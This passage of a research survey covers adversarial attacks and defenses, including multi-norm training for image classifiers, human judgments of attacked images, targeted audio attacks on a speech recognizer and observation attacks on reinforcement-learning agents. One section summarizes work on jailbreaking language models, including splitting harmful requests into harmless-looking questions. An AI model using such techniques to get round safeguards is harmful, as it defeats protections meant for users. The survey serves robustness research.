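| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| The same, after mixed training | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| Trained on ℓ2 attacks | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| The same, after mixed training | 51.9% | 79.2% | 58.8% | 49.7% |

An ℓ1 limit of 12 allows a much smaller total change than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows about 96 across all 3,072 values. But the ℓ1 attacker can concentrate that change on 12 values and move each one from 0 to 1. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a limit of 8/255 has not been trained on such large changes to single values. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 36.7% accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and 0% under an ℓ1 limit of 255.

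One remedy is to run all three attacks (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) on every training image and train on the one that gives the highest loss. On a small network, this took 466 seconds per epoch, compared with 151 for training against ℓ∞ attacks alone. Croce and Hein's method runs only one attack per batch, either ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and favors the one that currently causes more errors. It took 160 seconds per epoch, and both methods classified 42.2% of images correctly under all three attacks.

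The method can leave out ℓ2 attacks because, if neither of two perturbations changes a linear classifier's label, no weighted average of them does either. The averages of permitted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations include every ℓ2 perturbation up to a length of about 0.62, above the table's limit of 0.5. Networks aren't linear, but those trained this way did resist ℓ2 attacks.

Mixed training still lowers accuracy on some measures. The first network in the table lost 11.3 points under ℓ∞, the norm that RobustBench would have ranked it by. When Croce and Hein trained a small network from scratch on the worst of the three attacks, its accuracy under all three was 44.0%, compared with 6.3% for ℓ∞ training, but its clean accuracy was 80.4% instead of 84.0%.

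Later methods have improved on this only slightly. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) found that one epoch of training on ℓ1 attacks removes much of a network's ℓ∞ robustness. They added a penalty that keeps the network's outputs similar under the two attacks, and reached 53.3% under all three norms on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23%, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods.

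### Changes that no norm limit covers

Croce and Hein also tested smaller networks against attacks that none of them had been trained on. Some replace a small patch or the frame of the image. Others stretch the image elastically, change the numbers that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels, or add artificial fog, snow or striped noise optimized to fool the network.

| Attack | Ordinary training | ℓ∞ training | Mixed training |
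|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| A few pixels | 0.1% | 7.3% | 39.5% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 37.7% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| Striped noise | 35.0% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| Stretching | 0.2% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| JPEG values | 0.0% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| Worst of the eight for each image | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.9% |

ℓ∞ training helps against most attacks it wasn't meant for, sometimes a great deal, though it made the network perform worse in fog. But an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would still defeat the network on almost every image.

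Training against stronger ℓ∞ attacks can make a model less robust to other attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored models on each attack, with 100 meaning that a model does as well as the best models trained on that attack. When they raised the ℓ∞ limit used in training from 4/255 to 32/255 on 100 ImageNet classes, the score under ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score on six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Clean accuracy also fell, from 83.9% to 70.8%, which explains only part of the decline in the average score.

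A similar conflict arises with semantic attacks, which usually include changes such as rotation, brightness and hue. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes training on norm-limited attacks and 18 semantic ones. Giving the norm-limited attacks more weight improved robustness to them and shifted the balance away from the semantic ones, while overall robust accuracy hardly changed.

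### How well people do on attacked images

A score of 100% may be the wrong target, because some permitted changes might alter what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team labeled every attacked image, marked their confidence as high or low, and then labeled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labeled the attacked images.

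On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that the model got wrong. If they had also been right about the 7,371 that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, compared with the model's 73.71%. The team concluded that roughly 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

By a stricter count, the team found fewer invalid images: 727, or 7.3% of the test set. They called an image valid if at least two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The rest were too ambiguous to recognize.

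A model's distance from 100% overstates how far it is from human performance. The best model scored 26 points below 100% but 17 points below humans. Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%, so the gap stays at 17 points. Most of the model's shortfall is therefore a real weakness.

But these numbers are rough. All three people belonged to the team, and nobody checked whether people would get the other 7,371 images right. The three were also wrong about more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack can't explain all of their errors on the altered ones. The attack targeted the model, and one designed to fool people might have lowered human accuracy further.

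Dropping the invalid images can also inflate the model's score, since another permitted perturbation might fool it while leaving the object recognizable. The figure for humans is close to the plateau that the team's scaling laws predict, but that plateau is so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence.

### When the image changes class and the model's answer does not

Suppose an attack turns a picture of a horse into what people see as a dog. If the model now answers "dog", the benchmark counts an error. If it still answers "horse", the benchmark counts a success, although the answer is now wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the second kind of image an invariance adversarial example. If O(x) is the label that people give to x, it satisfies

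C(x + δ) = C(x), O(x + δ) ≠ O(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where people must still recognize x + δ as belonging to some class. Ordinary adversarial examples show that a model is too sensitive, while these show that it is not sensitive enough.

No single limit ε on the size of a change separates changes that alter what an image shows from changes that people can barely see. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length is almost invisible. A model that ignores every change of that length will miss the pineapple, but one that responds to some of them may also react to changes that people can barely see.

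A distance measure that matched human judgment would solve the problem, but finding one is provably as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, one labeled example per class would be enough to classify every input, because each input would be closest to the example from its own class.

Researchers tested existing models on MNIST, where networks can resist large perturbations. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts, then made the digit look more like that image while staying within a perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

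One of the models had a certificate guaranteeing the correct test label on 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change up to this limit of 0.4. But the model agreed with people on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but people often give the changed images a different label from the one it guarantees.

Adversarial training made this problem worse. When images had been changed at ε = 0.3 so that people saw a new class, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. Training with larger limits further lowered agreement with people's labels, and even limits below 0.1 did some harm. The robustness from training mostly ends at the training limit, so a network trained at 0.3 resists very little at 0.4, but its insensitivity to real changes of class extends past that limit.

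A model can be insensitive to changes that reverse the true class and still score well, because the test data leave out the cases that would reveal this. Suppose the true class is the sign of one input value, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. In the collected data, a second value of 1 or −1 nearly always has the same sign. A classifier that uses only the second value is very accurate and resists every ℓ∞ change below 1. But an attacker can reverse the true class by moving the first value slightly more than 0.5, and the classifier's answer will not change. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels in MNIST is like the second value, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well but has little to do with what makes an 8.

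An ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so these results don't show that current CIFAR-10 models have the problem to the same degree. But in other research, perturbations of 25/255 changed how people label CIFAR-10 images. Even 8/255 is sometimes enough to mislead people, as shown by the images that misled both Bartoldson's model and most of its judges.

### Attackers who need not hide their changes

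Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attackers would need changes too small for people to see. They didn't find a convincing one. The attackers they did find have other constraints:

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable. The viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind cropping or a filmed television screen.
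- Someone on a list of banned visitors has to get past face recognition without looking odd to the guards. Any believable disguise will do.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch instead of altering a given one.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

Even an attacker who wants to hide a change does not have to keep it small in any norm. A one-pixel shift of an image is hard to see, but it changes pixels where black meets white by the full range of pixel values.

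Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the MNIST network of Mądry's team, which had withstood many attempts to fool it within its ℓ∞ limit. They changed only the background, at least a few pixels away from the digit, but by any amount. The digits stayed easy to read, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random straight lines across the image also fooled the network, with a median of 6 queries.

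The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. This takes about 20 attempts on average if the model is 95% accurate on such images, and about 8 if it is 87.3% accurate, like the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that a defense makes a system less secure if it lowers this accuracy, unless its designers can show otherwise for a particular use.

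Ian Goodfellow, one of the team, disagreed in the same paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find, repeat and transfer to other models. The right balance between clean and robust accuracy then depends on how often attacks happen. In the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, for example, the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall than the ordinary one if an attacker perturbs more than about 6% of the inputs, each by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5. This calculation assumes that attackers stay within that limit, an assumption that Gilmer and colleagues reject.

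### The case for an artificial problem

Goodfellow's team originally meant norm-limited attacks as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. With a norm limit, a program can check whether an attack succeeded, whereas with a vaguer limit such as "the content must stay the same", people would have to judge what the image shows for every attack.

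A model that fails against perturbations within a small limit is also vulnerable to attackers with more freedom, who can use the same perturbations. Resisting small perturbations is therefore necessary for security against these attackers, but not sufficient. This holds only if the limit is too small for a perturbation to change an image's true class, and even 8/255 is not small enough for every image.

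Carlini and colleagues give a reason to measure robustness that doesn't depend on attackers. Some models are more accurate than people on ordinary inputs but do no better than guessing under perturbations that hardly affect people. Robustness is therefore a measure, separate from accuracy, of how far machine perception differs from human perception.

The hope that solutions would carry over has mostly failed so far. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the best defenses optimize the norm-limited score directly, and the results on patches and ℓ1 attacks show how narrow the benefit can be. But the failure to solve the toy problem is informative too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that if researchers can't solve carefully defined problems, they have little hope of solving the less well-defined problems that language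 models present. They think that these newer problems are harder in three ways:

- **To define.** Besides the lack of a norm limit and of a formal definition of harm, some work lets the attacker retrain the model.
- **To solve.** Certified defenses need an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Without one, developers train on known attacks or add filters.
- **To evaluate.** A defense that refuses every request is safe but useless, and a filter that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test.

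Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that the problems look harder only because researchers now study real security instead of a simplified substitute. Another objection is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't need the right answer for every input. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what a model must never output or to test that it never does. A further objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They answer that this is progress against typical attacks, but most models still fail against the worst ones.

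Rando and colleagues' argument is stronger for methods than for whole systems. Training on known jailbreaks gives little protection against new ones, much as training on one norm may give little against another. But a company can also limit queries, ban users and check outputs, none of which helps a classifier in the standard white-box test. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but warn that they make a system harder for outsiders to test. They recommend that researchers state whether a paper is about a real threat or about scientific understanding, and use precisely defined problems when the goal is understanding. As one example, they mention jailbreaks that may only add a prefix of fixed length.

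## Attacks on observations in sequential models

Most of the models discussed so far take one image and give one answer. Many others process a sequence. For example, a speech recognizer turns a recording into a sentence, and a game-playing agent chooses a new action for every frame. An attacker can compute input gradients for these models too, but a change at one step can affect what happens at later steps.

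### Text and recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that carries information forward. At step t it computes

h_t = φ(h_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the current input and h_t is the new state. Because the network feeds its own output back into itself, the chain rule does not apply to it directly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed the loop by unrolling it, which means writing out one copy of the network per step. After three steps the state is φ(φ(φ(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃). This is an ordinary chain of functions, so it has a gradient with respect to each of the three inputs.

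One attack targeted a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and represents each one by 128 numbers. The attack computes the gradient for one word's numbers and replaces the word with the vocabulary word that comes closest to moving them in the direction that favours the other label. It repeats this elsewhere in the review until the label changes. Replacing about 9 words out of 71 on average changed the label of every one of 2,000 reviews.

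These changes are easy to see. One attacked review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", so the method is more like adding good words to spam than making an invisible change to a photograph. The attacked reviews also came from the training set, which the network classified perfectly, whereas it classified 78.21% of test reviews correctly.

To change one step of a network's output sequence, Papernot and colleagues looked for input steps that strongly affect that step and hardly affect the other output steps. They demonstrated this on an artificial ten-step sequence but gave no success rate.

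### Making a speech recognizer output a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech recognizer. DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. It turns a string of these characters into text by merging repeats and then deleting the blanks. If "–" is the blank, "aab––b" becomes "abb".

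Many strings lead to the same sentence, so the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. The loss used in training, called CTC loss, is minus the logarithm of this sum. To make the recognizer output a target sentence t, the attacker solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · L_CTC(x + δ, t) subject to loudness(δ) ≤ τ.

Whenever this succeeds, the attacker lowers τ and tries again, stopping when they find no solution. The change's loudness is measured in decibels relative to the recording, so at −31 dB the largest change is about 2.8% of the recording's highest peak.

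Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong sentences for each. The attack succeeded every time, and they counted only exact transcriptions. They ran similar tests with other goals:

| Goal | Mean loudness of the change | Largest change relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Turn speech into a chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Turn classical music into a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
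| Produce text at the maximum rate, 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Make the recognizer output nothing | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

A level of −31 dB is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The changes varied a lot, and the upper end of the 95% range was −15 dB, or 18% of the recording's peak amplitude. Each attack took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes per attack when ten ran together.

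Carlini and Wagner reduced the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB by replacing CTC loss with a margin loss for each character, which stops optimizing a character once it matches the target. These quieter attacks worked reliably only when the recognizer took the most likely character in each frame. Recognizers that compared several candidate strings often produced text close but not identical to the target.

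FGSM could make the recognizer transcribe a recording incorrectly but could not make it output a chosen sentence, because the loss soon stopped falling in the direction of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner concluded that linearity does not explain adversarial examples in audio. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since one exact sentence is a much harder target than any wrong answer, and FGSM rarely produces a chosen label on ImageNet either.

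The altered recordings also stopped working when someone played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. Carlini and Wagner made versions that still worked after MP3 compression by computing the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged. These versions had about 15 dB more distortion. Physical attacks on images had faced a similar obstacle until researchers optimized over many viewing conditions.

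### Agents, and the first attacks on them

A recording is complete before the recognizer processes it, whereas an agent's actions affect what it will observe next. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual model. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's state s, such as a camera image, and chooses an action a. The agent then gets a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on s and a.

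The agent chooses actions according to its policy π, which assigns a probability π(a | o) to each action a after observation o. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Many methods also estimate Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

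An evasion attack on an agent usually changes its observations, though an attacker could also interfere with the environment, rewards, actions or policy. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM to agents that play four Atari games from the last four frames of the screen. The frames have no labels for the correct action, so they assumed that a trained agent's top-ranked action is correct and raised the loss for that action.

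DQN, one of the three training methods tested, produces a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Its output jumps from one action to another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the attack only, the Q-values were turned into probabilities with a softmax, which gave a usable gradient.

Perturbations within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more in many cases. That limit is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale, so the change disappears when the frame is stored as an ordinary image. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the system, not what appears on a screen or in front of a camera. With an ℓ1 limit, which allows large changes to a few pixels, the attack on one Pong agent drew a fake ball below the real one.

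Perturbations that Huang and colleagues computed on one agent also lowered the scores of separately trained agents. The drop was smaller than when they computed the perturbations on the attacked agent itself, and smaller still when the two agents were trained with different methods, but it remained large in most games.

### Choosing when to attack

Huang's team perturbed every frame. In Pong most of this effort is wasted, because it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead limited the number of steps that the attacker may perturb. An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose them, far too many to try, so they used a simple rule. The attacker computes

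c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

and attacks only if c(s) is above a threshold. If three actions have probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, then c is 0.01 and the attacker waits. If they have 95%, 3% and 2%, then c is 0.93 and the attacker uses a targeted perturbation to make the agent take its least favorite action.

In five Atari games, this attack reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step did, but it attacked only about a quarter as many steps. The rule assumes that a well-trained agent has strong preferences only when the choice matters, so it would work less well on an agent that is confident even when the choice doesn't matter.

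Lin and colleagues also tried to lure agents into a state chosen by the attacker. They trained a network to predict future frames from a sequence of actions, then searched for a sequence that would lead to the chosen state. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action in this sequence. The attacker then observes the result and plans again. In three of the five games, the attack brought the agent to the chosen state within 40 steps in more than 70% of attempts.

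### What errors cost over a whole episode

A classifier's error on one image doesn't affect its answer on the next, but an agent's error can affect later steps. The same error rate can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the agent can recover. If each attacked step has an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, the agent finishes 100 steps with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To finish 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers get about 26% of attacked images wrong, and an agent that made fatal errors at that rate would complete ten steps about 5% of the time.

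When the agent can undo its errors, the error rate overstates the harm. If correcting each wrong move adds one step, a 5% error rate makes a 100-step task only about five steps longer.

Real tasks contain some steps where an agent can recover from bad observations and others where it practically can't. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. In open country, an agent can lose nearly all its information for a while and still recover. On the bridge, the same loss makes crossing practically impossible. An attacker who can recognize the bridge needs to cause very few errors, so an average error rate per step is a poor measure of the damage a good attacker could do.

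### When the agent sees a false state

In 2020 Huan Zhang and others gave this problem a formal definition, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step has three parts:

1. The environment is in state s, and the attacker shows the agent a false state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted perturbations, such as all states within ε of s.
2. The agent chooses an action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
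3. The environment gives a reward and moves to a new state according to s and a. The false state has no effect except through the action.

If the policy is fixed, finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to s′. When the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | s, a).

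Everything in this sum is fixed except the attacker's choice of ŝ, so the attacker faces an ordinary decision problem in which showing a false state is the action and the agent's losses are the rewards. Any standard training method can then produce an attacker. Unlike an attack that maximizes the loss at each step separately, this attacker can plan ahead, for example by letting the agent walk normally toward a place where one mistake will be fatal.

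Defending is harder because, under attack, there may be no policy that is best in every state at once. An ordinary decision process has such a policy because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the attacker can make either look like the other. The agent earns 1 for going left in A or right in B, and 0 otherwise. Always going left earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and always going right earns the reverse. Let p and q be the agent's probabilities of going left when it sees A and B. The attacker can reduce its average reward to min(p, q) in state A and 1 − max(p, q) in state B. These never add up to more than 1, so no policy can earn the best possible reward of 1 in both states.

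*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) rules out such cases by permitting only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Earlier work had proved that, under this restriction, a best robust policy exists and is the same as the best ordinary policy, so in principle the agent can become robust without giving up any reward. The restriction resembles the assumption in image classification that no permitted perturbation changes what the image shows, and it is just as hard to guarantee in practice.

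### Defenses against learned attackers

A common defense is to penalize the policy for reacting to small changes. Zhang's team added a term like this to the training loss:

κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) ).

As in TRADES, KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so computing it doesn't require knowing the right action. The constant κ sets the weight of the penalty. RADIAL instead computes bounds on how a perturbation can affect the network and penalizes bad bounds, and WocaR combines a smoothness penalty with an estimate of the worst-case return. Another option is to train the policy against the strongest attacker that can be found, as in adversarial training.

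Li and colleagues compared these defenses on simulated walking robots, whose observations are numerical measurements of their bodies rather than images. The table gives average returns for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with ε = 0.05. All the agents use PPO, a standard training method. The one-step attack changes the agent's action probabilities as much as it can at each step. The first learned attacker, SA-RL, chooses perturbations directly. The second, PA-AD, learns which way to push the policy and uses FGSM to find a perturbation that pushes it that way.

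| Training | No attack | One-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 4,662 | 4,507 | 719 | 336 |
| Smoothness penalty (Zhang's team) | 4,875 | 4,833 | 3,356 | 997 |
| RADIAL | 2,531 | 2,316 | 426 | 1,353 |
| WocaR | 4,226 | 4,373 | 2,385 | 1,064 |
| Strongest attacker | 2,095 | 1,944 | 1,270 | 1,460 |
| BAR-PPO (Li and colleagues) | 4,732 | 4,750 | 4,285 | 2,699 |

Ordinary PPO, which has no defense, keeps 97% of its return under the one-step attack but only 7% under a learned attacker. An agent trained with the smoothness penalty keeps almost all of its return under the one-step attack, partly because the penalty reduces the quantity that attack tries to increase, but PA-AD lowers the agent's return by four fifths. Earlier claims of robustness based on one-step attacks were therefore much too optimistic.

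Neither learned attacker is always stronger, so a tester should run both and report the lower return. Even that return is only an upper bound on the agent's return under the strongest possible attack, because training an attacker can fail just as training an agent can. Returns also vary widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,192 for BAR-PPO under PA-AD.

### Why robust agents earn less

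Training against the strongest attacker ranked second in the table by worst result, but it cut the return without an attack by more than half. On the other three robots in the study, the cuts were 32%, 68% and 72%. According to the theory, the best robust policy is also the best ordinary one, so these losses are unexpected.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how training searches for a good policy, which is in small steps toward higher returns. If training scores each policy by its return under the strongest attack, fragile policies get very low scores, and many of them lie between the starting point and the best policy. The search can then stop at a policy that is robust but mediocre. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting points ended at such a policy.

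BAR-PPO therefore trains against a weaker attacker, which maximizes the change in action probabilities instead of minimizing the return, and mixes in some ordinary training. In every environment, this raised the worst return to between 4% and 113% above that of the next best defense. Much of the conflict between reward and robustness on these tasks thus came from the training method, but not necessarily all of it, since BAR-PPO still lost 34% to 64% of its return under the worst attack.

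Schott and colleagues also vary the attacker's strength, but from state to state. The agent must still be able to obtain a share α of the return that the worst attack could take away. Suppose the best possible return from some state is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one. With α = 0.6, the attack must still allow a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The attack can therefore be stronger in open country than on the bridge.

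The experiments used one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but much worse at others. Agents trained with α = 0.6 had higher returns both without an attack and at every attack strength tested.

### Observations that show something else

Some defenses for agents that take images as input use a diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame, much like the purifiers for image classifiers. Unlike those purifiers, they can also use the previous frames to infer what the next one should look like. Small pixel perturbations have little effect on these defenses.

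Ezgi Korkmaz had already questioned whether norm limits were the right test for agents, and proposed perturbations that do not depend on the policy, such as slightly rotating or shifting the whole frame. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by generating entirely new frames. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model trained on normal play to predict the next frame from the last few. While the model removes noise, the attacker uses a gradient to steer it toward frames that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network keeps the frame realistic.

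One version of SHIFT generates false frames from the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed pedestrians from a crosswalk and left the rest of the scene unchanged. The other version generates them from the false frames the agent has seen, so it can gradually create a false sequence in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

The table shows how well these attacks worked against DP-DQN, a diffusion-based defense, in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. An undefended agent scores 34.1 when it is not attacked.

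| Attack | Score | Steps at which the action changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Small shift of the frame | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT, true history | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT, false history | 10.6 | 51.4% |

A one-degree rotation, which requires no knowledge of the policy, harmed the agent more than either norm-limited attack. It changed more actions than the first version of SHIFT did but harmed the agent much less, because many of the changed actions did not matter.

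Sun and colleagues also let SHIFT attack only the most important 25% of steps, which it identifies by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, a rule much like Lin's. The version with a false history lowered the score to 7.4, further than when it attacked every step. But this version also shows generated frames between attacks to keep the false history going, so the agent never sees a true frame. With the version that shows true frames between attacks, the score was 28.0.

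These results are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a norm-limited defense in practice, though they do not contradict the claims made for such defenses within their limits. If the attacker has erased a pedestrian from a frame, no policy can find the pedestrian from that frame alone. This is the two-state example with "crosswalk clear" and "crosswalk occupied" as the states. The defender would need other information, such as earlier frames that are inconsistent with a pedestrian suddenly vanishing, or a single true frame, which would expose an imaginary journey. SHIFT is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must know the policy and its defenses, see the true state and replace frames in real time.

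### A common benchmark

Researchers usually test agents with their own programs and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a shared library and used it to test 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. The agents' training methods include DQN, PPO and SAC. The defenses include smoothing, which replaces each observation with the average of the last three, and a detector, which replaces suspicious observations with the last one that looked normal. They scored each combination by averaging the agent's return over perturbation limits from 0 to 0.05 and dividing that average by the agent's return without attack or defense, so a score of 1 means no loss.

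| Agent and task | Attack | No defense | Smoothing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, landing | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| DQN, landing | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | −2.019 |
| SAC, landing | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| SAC, highway | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |
| PPO, highway | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Smoothing recovered about 40% of the SAC agent's lost return on the landing task, but it nearly halved the return of the SAC agent on the highway task, which the attack had not harmed. On both tasks, the detector did far more damage than the attacks. A defense for an agent therefore needs testing on ordinary episodes first, since a delay or distortion that would be acceptable in a classifier can make a spacecraft crash.

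Some of the scores are suspicious. The highway PPO agent scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and defense in the study, as it would if it took the same action whatever it observed. On the landing task, FGSM harmed the DQN agent more than PGD did, which for a classifier would suggest that PGD was weak. Each of PGD's ten steps was a tenth of the perturbation limit, so it could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. Both attacks also maximize the loss at a single time step, and a higher loss does not always mean a lower return.

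The benchmark from Mohan and colleagues makes it much easier to compare agents on equal terms. However, its attacks are not adapted to the defense, and none uses a learned attacker, so a good score is still weak evidence of robustness.

### Guaranteed returns

A certificate for a classifier guarantees one label, while a certificate for an agent can guarantee an action in a given state or a minimum return for a whole episode. CARRL (2020), an early method for certifying actions, passes intervals through the network to find the lowest Q-value each action could have, given the uncertainty about the true state. The agent then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

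Guarantees about the return mostly rely on randomized smoothing, with fresh Gaussian noise added to every observation. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the fact that noise makes a perturbed observation hard to distinguish from an unperturbed one. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker shifts an observation by at most ε in ℓ1, the probability of any event can change by at most

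2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution below t standard deviations. For ε = σ this is 38%. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and an agent averages 0.95 with the noise but without an attack. Under attack it still averages at least 0.57.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the perturbation grows. At ε = 4σ the possible change is 95%, which leaves almost nothing guaranteed. The noise on the landing task had σ = 0.05, so that point is ε = 0.2.

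The limit ε covers the whole episode rather than each step. Under an ℓ2 limit, a total of 0.5 spread evenly over 100 steps allows only 0.05 per step, so these certificates cover much weaker attackers than those in the Walker2d table, who get a fresh limit at every step. The calculation also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi showed in 2021 that this is the worst case for average returns under a total ℓ2 limit. Li, Panda and Xiang extend the assumption to other norms and a different measure of return.

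Their measure penalizes variable returns as well as low ones:

(1/β) · log E[ exp(β · return) ], with β < 0.

For β close to zero, this measure is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance of the return, so a more negative β means more risk aversion. In experiments, agents trained with moderate risk aversion had higher guaranteed returns than ordinary agents, even when the guarantee was for the average return. The benefit grew as β fell to about −0.7 and began to decline at −0.8.

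In a simple maintenance problem, a machine gradually wears out, and the agent can repair it early at a cost of 2 or wait until it fails and pay 5. The best policy is to repair once wear passes some threshold. A risk-averse agent sets this threshold lower, so it usually still repairs a badly worn machine that an attacker has made look somewhat less worn. If the agent is too risk-averse, it repairs machines that are nearly new, and the extra repairs cost more than the protection saves.
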